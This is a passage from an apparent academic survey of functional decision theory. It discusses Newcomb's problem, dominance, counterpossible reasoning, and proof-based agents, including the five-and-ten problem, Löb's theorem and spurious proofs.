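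Ian Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* defends CDT with a similar distinction, between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. This supports Lewis's reply that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. An FDT theorist can answer that the opportunity depends on what the agent's function returns. But then the argument from utility needs subjunctive dependence as a premise, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that such dependence matters to choice.

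Average earnings are also a poor guide when the comparison includes only a few problems. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. He supports this with a case with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

Demski proposes judging responses by the probabilities that define the problem. This would make the standard more exact, at least for problems with a single agent and no uncertainty about logic. But the updateless agent chooses using those same probabilities. Schwarz and MacAskill have no reason to adopt the standard, because they think those probabilities are out of date once the agent has seen the boxes.

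### Precommitment and information

Before the transparent boxes are filled, Carl expects to earn $11,000. If he could commit to leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box, he would expect $990,010, so he would pay up to $979,010 for that commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue for leaving the $1,000 even without a commitment.

1. It is rational to bind oneself in advance to leaving the $1,000.
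2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without having bound oneself.
3. So it is rational to leave the $1,000 in any case.

Causal theorists can accept the first premise and reject the second, because the commitment and the act have different effects. Making the commitment fills the box, while leaving the money behind afterwards only costs the agent $1,000. If Carl had bound himself and then saw a full box, he would pay up to $1,000 to be released. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and Joyce accept this change of mind as rational.

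Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use. CDT tells Carl, an agent who follows it, to stop following it in future Newcomb-like problems, except those where the prediction has already been made. The broader principle is that an agent who can rationally choose a plan should be able to carry it out rationally. Schwarz grants that this principle is intuitive, but describes a scenario in which some forms of CDT violate it, even for an ideally rational agent whose desires don't change and who learns nothing new between choices.

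Self-endorsement still can't be an unconditional requirement, because in a world where followers of FDT are burned, Fiona would also want to become a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is stable, as far as they know, in fair problems, so this argument also depends on the missing definition of fairness.

An everyday example illustrates how much trouble commitments might save. Someone values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and values skipping a session at $1,000. Carl skips today because he doesn't think going would make his later selves go. Fiona sees no relevant difference between today's decision and next week's, so she supposes she will go every time or never. If getting fit takes 36 visits, going costs her $36,000, far less than the $1,000,000 she gains. The example works only if the decisions are alike. If Fiona is tired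 or has a cold next week, her function may get a different input, and then today's output no longer settles what she will do.

The argument from information relies on a common principle in economics that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, since she can always ignore it. An EDT agent violates this principle. Without a blindfold, she takes both boxes when she sees that box B is full, so she can expect $11,000. If she wears a blindfold, and the predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it, she takes only box B and can expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

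Fiona gains from seeing the boxes, because she can take the $1,000 in the rare cases where B is empty. She expects $990,010 when she can see them and $990,000 when she can't. Carl wouldn't buy a blindfold either, since he takes both boxes whether or not he can see them. This example therefore counts against EDT but not CDT.

The weak point of this argument is the principle that a rational agent should not want to avoid information. The mathematician I. J. Good published a well-known theorem supporting it in 1967, but Schwarz discusses counterexamples. In the transparent boxes problem, the information harms the agent because the predictor responds to how she would use it. An agent is not obviously irrational for wanting to avoid information when someone else will treat her worse for having it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this argument and the one from precommitment get their force from the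 argument from utility. They would be prepared to endorse precommitting or avoiding information if an agent did earn more by doing so.

### Dominance

The traditional case for two-boxing also has a simple form.

1. Whether box B is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
2. The agent's choice makes no difference to whether box B is full.
3. If one act pays more than another in every possible state, and the choice between them makes no difference to which state holds, the agent should not choose the lower-paying act.
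4. So she should take both boxes.

An act that pays more in this way is said to dominate the other. The dispute is over the second premise, because each theory has its own account of what makes a difference. On FDT's account the premise is false, and two-boxing no longer pays more. Dominance can also be defined evidentially, so that an act dominates another if learning that one had performed it would be better news. By that definition, refraining from smoking dominates smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

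Schwarz puts the idea behind the argument without mentioning states, saying that an agent should not choose an act if she knows it would make her worse off than some identifiable alternative. But the theories differ on what "would" happen. Carl says a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, while Fiona says the one-boxer would probably have been much poorer.

Levinstein and Soares designed the Death on Olympus case to make causal dominance look like a bad guide. Death again predicts perfectly where the agent will be, and survival is now worth $1,000. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

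| Where she goes | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities pay more than Olympus wherever Death is, so Carl never climbs it. He goes to one of the cities, dies and gets nothing. Fiona supposes that Death's location would change with her output, so she climbs Olympus and gets $500. Unlike in the random coin case, Carl's choice here doesn't depend on how a causal theorist deals with instability, because every standard version of CDT excludes dominated acts.

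Otherwise, the disagreement is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Carl knows he will end up with less than Fiona, and he thinks she threw away a better option. The case may persuade people who have no settled view about Newcomb's problem, but committed two-boxers can answer it as they answer Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't decide between theories, because every theory has its own version of dominance, and they prefer to compare what agents earn. MacAskill makes the same complaint about comparing earnings. Supporters of each theory think its recommendations maximise expected utility, properly understood, so one can't declare a winner in the classic cases without deciding which understanding is right.

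### Similar choices without logical variables

FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. Several philosophers have tried to justify some of the same choices without this supposition.

One attempt, Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), stays within causal decision theory and argues that causal theorists should take one box. Spohn has the agent use a "reflexive" model of her decision, which represents how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act. Those states can also cause the prediction, so a model that includes them can connect act and prediction through causes alone. Spohn applies the same method to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a reward for intending today to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and concludes that the agent should drink it. Levinstein and Soares call his theory a very non-standard version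 of CDT and the one possible exception to their claim that CDT never climbs Olympus.

A causal link of this kind needs a causal history. It fits a predictor who has studied the agent, but it is harder to apply to two agents who have no common past and happen to reason in exactly the same way. FDT treats them as twins because they compute the same function.

A second approach starts from binding, the subject of Christopher Meacham's *Binding and its Consequences* (2010), which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT. The simplest binding rule tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do, given the chance. If she judges possible commitments by what they would cause, she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. But she defects against her twin, because binding herself to cooperate would not have caused the twin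 to cooperate. The rule therefore agrees with FDT when a commitment could have influenced the predictor, but not when the link is purely logical.

Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. For an agent who values her twin's winnings as much as her own, cooperating is better whatever the twin does. With the payoffs used earlier, together they get $2,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 if the twin cooperates, and $1,001,000 instead of $2,000 if the twin defects. An agent who is proud or vengeful enough would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, and a blackmailer who knows this will probably leave her alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have favoured such motives, which would explain why people often behave in ways that would look irrational if they were purely selfish.

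Causal agents with the right concerns don't solve the original problems, in which the payoffs are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. An agent who loves her twin, for example, isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz's agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even when she can see inside them. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks two-boxing is rational and such situations hardly ever arise in a world like ours. He is proposing a way to design an agent that does well, and he thinks a causal agent with the right concerns would avoid most of the losses that FDT's supporters attribute to CDT.

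## Supposing that a fixed function gives a different output

Fiona compares her options by supposing that her decision function returns each of them in turn. But a mathematical function has the same output for a given input in every possible world. If her function returns *one-box* on her present inputs, it could not have returned *two-box* on them, just as 6288 and 1048 could not have added up to 7337. The conditional "If my function returned *two-box*, box B would probably be empty" is then a counterpossible, which means that its "if" clause could not be true.

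Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Levinstein and Soares agree in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles.

### If every counterpossible is true

According to Stalnaker's (1968) and Lewis's (1973) theories of conditionals, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it is trivially true whatever C is. "If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a working calculator would show 7337" is true, but so is "If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a working calculator would show 12."

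Timothy Williamson defends this standard view, but not everyone accepts it. Francesco Berto and three colleagues replied to him in 2018, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) cites both sides.

If the standard view is right, FDT can't rank an agent's options. Suppose Fiona knows for certain that her function returns *one-box* in Newcomb's problem. Every conditional that begins "if my function returned *two-box*" is then trivially true. Stalnaker's formula weights each payoff by the probability of such a conditional, so when she evaluates two-boxing, all four payoffs get a probability of 1 and the formula adds them up. If her function returned *two-box* instead, the same would happen to one-boxing.

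| What the function actually returns | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| *One-box* | $990,000 | $2,002,000 |
| *Two-box* | $2,002,000 | $11,000 |

Whichever option the function returns, the other one looks better. The $2,002,000 figure also doesn't depend on the predictor, since it would be the same if she tossed a coin.

### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz raises a similar problem by looking at how mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, accepts whatever follows, and rejects the supposition when she reaches a contradiction. But in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona supposes a false output in the same way, she can derive that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars and, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square.

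Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent doesn't need to evaluate every counterpossible, only those about things like how a prediction would change if her algorithm had a different output.

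The twin prime comparison is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians exploring the conjecture don't know whether it is true, whereas Fiona can predict that she will take one box. She must therefore consider two-boxing while nearly certain that her function doesn't return it.

Schwarz also doubts that Fiona's revised beliefs would obey the laws of probability, which require someone who is certain of some statements to be certain of everything they entail. When Fiona supposes that her function returns *two-box*, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she could hardly compare payoffs if she wondered whether 0 equals 1. But elementary arithmetic entails that her function returns *one-box*, so she would have to be certain of arithmetic and also of something it rules out. MacAskill mentions the same doubt in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

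Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem gives ordinary probabilities for either output, but only because it has no nodes for the definition of her function or for the arithmetic that determines the output. If someone added those nodes, she would have to decide which of them to let contradict the output she had set.

Yudkowsky and Soares might be happy to leave them out. They compare hypotheticals to notes that an agent makes on scratch paper for a calculation, and such notes may represent very little of the world. The comparison is reasonable, but the agent still needs a rule for what to leave out.

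MacAskill objects that a world with false arithmetic would be unrecognisable. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he finds that either mathematics is different throughout or every mathematical statement is true. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so they have to change too. He therefore imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value.

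If Fiona evaluated her options like this, she would rate whichever output her function returned as the best. Suppose a valueless world counts as $0. If the function returned *one-box*, she would compare $990,000 with $0, and if it returned *two-box*, she would compare $11,000 with $0. Both this approach and the standard view fail to rank the options, but in opposite directions.

### The dispute over Joyce's theorem

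Schwarz's worry about coherence gives him a second reason to doubt that Joyce's representation theorem supports FDT. His first was that in blackmail cases, the supposed act may not take place under the supposition. He also reads the theorem as requiring an agent's probabilities to stay coherent when the agent supposes an act, and FDT's impossible suppositions may make them incoherent.

These points don't rule out a similar theorem for FDT. Someone could try to prove one about preferences between outputs instead of acts. If Fiona supposes that her function returns *refuse*, then it does return *refuse* under that supposition, even if no blackmail letter arrives and she never has to refuse anything. That would handle the blackmail cases, but the proof would still need a coherent way to suppose a false output. Schwarz thinks such a theorem would be nice to have but FDT could do without one.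 He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem that may not apply.

### Imagining a different function

Fiona could try to avoid the problem by imagining she has a different decision function, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory, FDT′, that works this way. An FDT′ agent has a list of other functions. She works out how much utility she would get if she implemented each one instead of her own, then does what the best one would do. Her actual function *d*, which carries out this search, is not on the list.

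They argue that the counterpossible comes back in Newcomb's problem. The predictor forecasts the output of *d*. Suppose the agent imagines running another function, *f*, while the predictor still forecasts *d*. Her imagined act then no longer has to match the forecast. To make them match, she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* makes forecasts as if *d* behaved like *f*. But *d* doesn't behave like *f*, so she again needs to know what would follow if *d* gave an output it doesn't give.

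This argument assumes that the predictor would forecast *d* whatever function the agent had, but Newcomb's predictor makes forecasts about the agent. If she had been running *f* when the predictor studied her, it would have modelled *f* for ordinary causal reasons. The agent can therefore imagine having had a different function all along, and the forecast will change without her supposing anything mathematically impossible.

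Schwarz similarly suggests that an agent could simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is an ordinary contingent statement, because some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT and keeps this fixed in all her hypotheticals, and Schwarz says they don't explain why.

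One possible reason is that an agent may share no history with her twin. Suppose aliens independently developed Fiona's decision function, and she plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against one of them. If she imagines being a different kind of agent, the alien still has the old function and its choice doesn't change, so she defects. If she supposes instead that the function they share returns *cooperate*, the alien cooperates too. Like Meacham's binding rule, Schwarz's supposition therefore misses purely logical links.

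Schwarz gives an example where this wider reach looks like a disadvantage. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having the child. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind of person who stays childless, his father's choice wouldn't change, and he could avoid the misery.

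A commenter objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that his father did face the same choice. The example still depends on how much the two choices have in common, which the story doesn't specify in detail.

The contingent supposition can also go wrong if the agent treats it as news, asking how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm returns a certain option. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, considers this reading in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). It is coherent as long as she gives every option a nonzero probability.

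But this turns FDT into a form of EDT that doesn't update on observations. Suppose a gene is correlated with two-boxing, and the predictor looks only at whether the agent has it. Learning that her algorithm returns *one-box* would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box. FDT should recommend taking both, as it does when a predictor looks only at eye colour. This version of FDT would also have the agent refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

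Bentham's Bulldog also considers having the agent count only what she would learn about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. This doesn't help, because the story could include an algorithm that checks whether each person has the lesion and, if so, harms her health and makes her more likely to smoke. An agent who learned that her own algorithm returned *refrain* would expect this other algorithm not to harm her health, so she would again refrain. To get FDT's answers, she has to ask what would have been different if she had been another kind of agent, rather than what she would learn by finding out that she was that kind of agent.

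### The function an agent has and the function she might have had

Kocurek argues that "if the agent's decision function returned B" is ambiguous. Suppose a woman's lottery ticket has the number 7. "The number on her ticket could have been even" is false if it means that 7 could have been even, but true if it means that she could have had a different ticket. Similarly, "the agent's decision function" can refer to the function the agent actually has, which Kocurek writes as δ, or to whatever function she has in each possible world, which he writes as δ̂. If δ doesn't return B, it couldn't have returned B, but δ̂ could have, because the agent could have had a function that does.

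Kocurek thinks the reading with δ̂ is arguably enough to get FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. He favours CDT and accepts these answers only for the sake of argument. He also thinks this reading suits most people better, because they don't know which function they implement. Asking what would happen if some function *f* gave a different output is useful to an agent only if she is certain that *f* is hers. His three examples don't include the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the same problem as before arises if the twins have no shared history.

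The two readings give the same results for an agent who satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1.

Here Δ is the decision situation, and "‖" means "on the supposition that". Kocurek's decision functions give each option *x* a value, and argmaxₓ picks the option with the highest value. In words, the agent is certain that she would still have her actual function if her function, whatever it might be, recommended *a*. She is also certain that she would still have her actual function if that actual function recommended *a*.

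The readings then agree because, by the condition, δ̂ is still δ whether we suppose that δ̂ recommends *a* or that δ does. Each supposition therefore makes the other certain. Given some modest further assumptions, an agent who makes either supposition will assign the same probabilities to everything else. If δ doesn't actually recommend *a*, she has to deal with a counterpossible on either reading.

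Counterfactual Robustness conflicts with Daniel Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. In some possible worlds, the agent has a different function that recommends *a*. An agent who satisfies Counterfactual Robustness skips these worlds and imagines an impossible one where her actual function recommends *a*.

Kocurek thinks a few people might satisfy the condition. Someone might discover her decision function through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist might become certain that she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. He finds the condition more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and notes that FDT's developers originally wanted a decision theory for artificial agents. The developers also often discuss what FDT recommends,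 rather than what an agent's algorithm recommends, which suggests they are thinking of agents who know they follow FDT.

The condition requires an artificial agent to keep the same source code even in its hypotheticals, so knowing its code isn't enough. Someone who is certain that her ticket has the number 7 can still imagine having bought number 8, and an agent that has read its code can imagine having different code. FDT's supporters have a reason to want this requirement when other machines run the same code, because changing the output of the shared function changes what all the copies do.

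### Three accounts of impossible suppositions

Kocurek doesn't think FDT fails if it does need counterpossibles, because philosophers have developed several accounts on which they aren't all trivially true. One approach adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. In an impossible world, a statement can be true while some of its logical consequences are not. So there is a world where Fiona's function returns *two-box* but arithmetic, atoms and predictors are otherwise as usual. A counterpossible is true if its "then" clause is true in the nearest worlds, possible or impossible, where its "if" clause is true.

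Adding impossible worlds avoids Schwarz's worry that everything would follow from a false output, since the rules of logic don't have to hold in them. It also answers MacAskill's claim that either all of mathematics would be different or every mathematical statement would be true. But if Fiona's function returns *two-box* in one impossible world where the predictor has forecast *two-box*, it also does so in another where the predictor has still forecast *one-box*. For FDT to recommend one-boxing, the world where the forecast matches must be nearer to the actual world, and adding impossible worlds doesn't explain why it would be.

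Grounding accounts extend causal graphs instead. One fact grounds another when it makes the other true without causing it, as a ball's being scarlet makes it red. These accounts add nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise and intervene on them as on any other node. Fiona's graph is very similar. If she sets 6288 + 1048 to 7337, every working calculator doing that sum shows 7337, and everything that isn't downstream of the sum stays the same. A contradiction can't spread, because she doesn't work out all the logical consequences of the change.

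But she needs to know where the arrows go. Since 6289 + 1047 is also 7336, should that sum change too? Neither sum is an obvious cause or ground of the other, so it isn't clear whether there should be an arrow between them or which way it should point.

The problem is even worse if she doesn't know what kind of change she is imagining. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a self-described speculative blog post, lists five ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336:

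- Taken literally, it leads to 0 ≠ 0, and then to no number being equal to itself.
- Addition could have an exception for these two numbers. Then 6289 + 1047 would still be 7336, but it would matter how one grouped the numbers in a longer sum.
- The plus sign could stand for another operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral "1048" could refer to a different number.
- People could write numbers in base 10 to the left of the equals sign and in base 16 to the right.

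The same choices arise for a decision function. Supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing could mean supposing that it uses a different procedure in general, that it makes an exception for this one problem, or that "FDT" is the name of a different theory. These suppositions would have different effects on what FDT agents do in other problems.

Three of the five readings change what the symbols mean but not the mathematics. Kocurek favors an account of this kind, which he developed with Ethan Jerzak. On this account, someone who supposes something impossible considers other interpretations of the words used to state it. For example, "6288 + 1048 is 7337" is true if "7337" refers to the number we call 7336. To evaluate a counterpossible, she considers every pair of an interpretation and a world that makes the "if" clause true, and checks whether the rest is also true at those pairs. Kocurek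 and Jerzak show that for a simple language with conditionals, this produces the same logic as the impossible worlds approach. The two approaches differ in more expressive languages.

This account also suggests an answer to Schwarz's worry about probability. Suppose an agent imagines that A and not-A are both true. If she gives "A and not-A" a probability of 1, she must also give 1 to A and 1 to not-A, but the laws of probability require those two probabilities to add up to 1.

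Kocurek answers that "not" and "and" may mean one thing in the agent's thoughts and another when a theorist states the laws of probability. He writes ¬ and ∧ for the words as the agent uses them, and − and ∩ for the theorist's ordinary classical versions. If P\* gives the agent's probabilities after she makes the supposition, then

P\*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, but P\*(A ∩ −A) = 0.

The laws hold in the theorist's language, because P\*(−A) still equals 1 − P\*(A), even though P\*(¬A) doesn't. Kocurek compares this with describing the beliefs of an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false. She might be less than certain of "A or not-A" as she understands it, but a theorist can describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities.

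The same approach could let Fiona be certain of sentences that conflict under their usual meanings, such as the laws of arithmetic and "my function returns *two-box*". That would help with the coherence requirement in Joyce's theorem, but not with the blackmail cases, where the supposed act may not happen.

The harder question is which interpretations she should use. Reinterpreting "my function returns *two-box*" doesn't by itself change what the predictor forecast, so she needs to choose only pairs in which the forecast matches. Kocurek acknowledges that which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and that the problem of counterpossibles therefore remains in a sense. He doubts that any single ranking of worlds or single graph will work for every purpose. He suggests that artificial agents could learn which rankings or graphs yield the most utility in a range of typical situations,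 though he would prefer a general account of how to assess these probabilities.

### Whether there is a fact to discover

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such an account exists. Suppose a predictor uses an algorithm similar but not identical to the agent's. The outputs of both are mathematical facts that couldn't have been different. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that nothing could determine whether the predictor's algorithm would also have returned something else if the agent's had, and that FDT therefore makes no recommendation in any realistic version of Newcomb's problem. The objection is less serious if the predictor uses an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, because the agent then has to imagine a change in only one function.

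Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by comparing it with CDT in a deterministic world, where an agent can perform only one act. Under CDT, she imagines performing other acts because agents who do this tend to make good choices, and under FDT she imagines a function giving different outputs for the same reason. They argue that any principled objection to saying that she can control a function's output would also apply to saying that she can control her act.

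Bentham's Bulldog replies that CDT doesn't require an agent to keep the initial state of the world fixed, so she never has to imagine that it determines one act while she performs another. This is a real difference between the theories. Even if the past makes one act inevitable, a different act is still logically possible, since the past could have been slightly different. Carl can therefore imagine the different act using ordinary possible worlds and probabilities. The comparison is a good reply to someone who thinks FDT gives agents magical powers over mathematics, but it doesn't tell Fiona how to imagine that a function gives an output it doesn't actually give.

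*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, proposes replacing counterpossibles with matches between the agent's decision process and other processes in the world. If the predictor looks only at a gene, the agent takes both boxes, because establishing a match would require someone to see the gene change depending on her decision. This seems closer to imagining a different δ̂ than to imagining a different output for δ.

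The proposal still requires the agent to know that a match would continue if she responded differently. It suggests that she can use whatever evidence would convince a person that the story is true, for example that a predictor is reliable, but admits that this might rely on human judgement for something the theory should provide.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use the contradictions instead of avoiding them. An agent who supposes that FDT returns something it doesn't can prove anything, including that 0 = 1. She can't prove that 0 = 1 by supposing the output FDT actually returns, provided that mathematics is consistent. She could therefore rule out every option that lets her prove 0 = 1 and choose the one that is left. The post acknowledges that nobody has given FDT a complete set of axioms, and that failing to prove a system consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

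A more basic problem is also that this method can only find the output of a function that someone has already defined. If an agent's function returned *two-box*, the method would rule out one-boxing and select two-boxing. FDT is supposed to return the best option, and to find it, she has to compare the consequences of all her options, including those the method rules out.

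## Attempts to work out logical links by proof and by probability

If Fiona already has a dependency graph, she can compare her options without a general theory of counterpossibles. But she can't use Pearl's methods for finding causal links to find the logical ones.

These methods need things to vary. Someone who recorded rain, wet roads and skids each day would have some days with all three and some with none, and she could look for patterns. To check whether wet roads cause rain, she could hose the road on randomly chosen days and see whether it rained more often. She can't do either with a sum, because every correct calculation of 6288 + 1048 gives 7336. She has no days with a different result to compare, and no experiment can change the result to 7337.

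She could vary the numbers instead. If two calculators have agreed on a thousand different sums, they will probably agree on the next one. Their agreement is evidence that both machines add, but it doesn't show what else would change if a particular sum had a different answer. It is also only a correlation, like the eye-colour predictor's good record.

According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a graph for updateless decision theory would have to represent more than exact copies of the agent's algorithm. For example, if an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's act and a separate source of randomness. It would also have to cover algorithms that correlate with the agent's but never refer to it. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory way to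 build such a graph, so they tried to do without one.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein treat the agent's whole environment as a program, E, which computes an outcome. The agent's algorithm, A, returns a policy. E may run A in several places, for example once in the agent and once in a predictor's simulation, and nobody has to mark where. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs output. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries every policy and looks for a proof of

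"If A returns this policy, E returns this outcome."

It adopts the first policy for which it finds one.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, E runs A for both players. The best outcome is $1,001,000, which requires one player to defect while the other cooperates. The agent finds no proof that either policy leads to this outcome. It then tries $1,000,000 and quickly proves that it gets this amount if A returns *cooperate*, since both players then cooperate. Like Fiona, it cooperates, but it worked out the link to its twin from the code.

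The method also handles a version of mechanical blackmail that defeats a CDT agent even if the agent can reprogram itself. The blackmailer is a researcher who predicts the agent's behavior from a copy of its original source code. The agent can reprogram itself after he takes the code but before he decides whether to blackmail it. A CDT agent sees no point in doing so, because changing itself won't affect what the copy does. The proof-based agent can prove that if A returns *refuse*, the copy refuses too and the blackmail never happens, so it refuses.

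Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a definition of the best policy, not as a practical program. The agent has to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can always determine. The method also works only if some policy provably leads to a definite outcome, so it doesn't cover environments that involve chance.

The proof-based approach can also miss a logical link that matters. In a game from Slepnev, an agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human doesn't know how the agent works in detail but has heard that it predicts people very well, so he writes 9 and expects it to write 1. The agent simulates him, proves that he writes 9, and writes 1. It treats his 9 as fixed, although he chose it because of what he expected an agent like this to do.

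### The five-and-ten problem

A proof-based agent can also get a much easier decision wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The environment simply pays whatever the agent takes. The agent knows both programs and follows these instructions:

- Spend a long time looking for a proof of "If I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
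- If you find such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take $5.
- Otherwise, take $10.

One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose arithmetic can prove "If P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P. Then it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

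□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. This is surprising because the claim sounds harmless for any statement.

Now let P be "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent eventually finds a proof of it.
2. In this proof *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent takes $5 and gets $5. This makes the part of P about taking $5 true.
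3. Since the agent doesn't take $10, the part about taking $10 is true as well. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistake, and the agent can't discover the problem by thinking longer. The agent also can't learn from experience, because it gets the $5 it expected and never finds out what it would have gotten by taking the $10 bill.

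Proof search, which found the link between the twins, therefore misses the link between picking up a bill and having it. An agent that intervened on its act would not make this mistake. Proof search fails here because it uses the "if" of classical logic, which doesn't distinguish "if" statements that are true because the payoff depends on the agent's output from those that are true only because the agent won't return that output.

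### Keeping out spurious proofs

The agent above takes $10 unless it finds a proof that $5 is better, which makes it easier to mislead with a spurious proof. It could instead search for proofs of what both bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill pays more according to the first proof it finds. It then takes $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If someone rewrites the environment so that it pays the same amounts but is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes.

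Anyone who controls the order of the search can also exploit it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid proof that the worse act is best. According to *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher*, the supplier differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

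Soares and Fallenstein's procedure of starting with the best outcome is a better defence. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that some act yields $10. If it found a proof that taking $5 yields $10, it would take $5 and get only $5. Löb's theorem can't produce such a proof, because finding it would make its conclusion false instead of true. The agent goes on to prove that taking $10 yields $10, and takes the $10.

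This protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns *low*, in a setting where *high*, *medium* and *low* lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't return *medium*, and therefore that if it returns *medium*, the outcome is worth 3. Someone using the procedure to find the program's best option might then get the answer *medium*. An account of logical links should be able to deal with simple programs, even if one could object that this one has no options. Soares and Fallenstein themselves ask whether a rock with "low" written on it would count as an agent.

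Under another safeguard, the chicken rule, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some act, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that act. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof can exist if arithmetic is consistent. The rule therefore blocks the spurious proof that taking $10 pays $0. The environment's code shows that taking $10 pays $10, so the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take $10.

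Once the agent has proved that $10 is better, its code allows it to take $5 only if the chicken rule makes it do so, which would require a proof that it won't take $5. So when it supposes that it takes $5, it is supposing that arithmetic is inconsistent. This is harmless when the payoff is a $5 bill, but causes trouble when the payoff depends on whether arithmetic is consistent.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation doesn't help much. If it is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work for that case. If it is unsure only because its hardware might fail, it will treat the act it doesn't expect as a symptom of damage, as the evidential agent did in the cosmic ray case.

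### Programs that cooperate by proof

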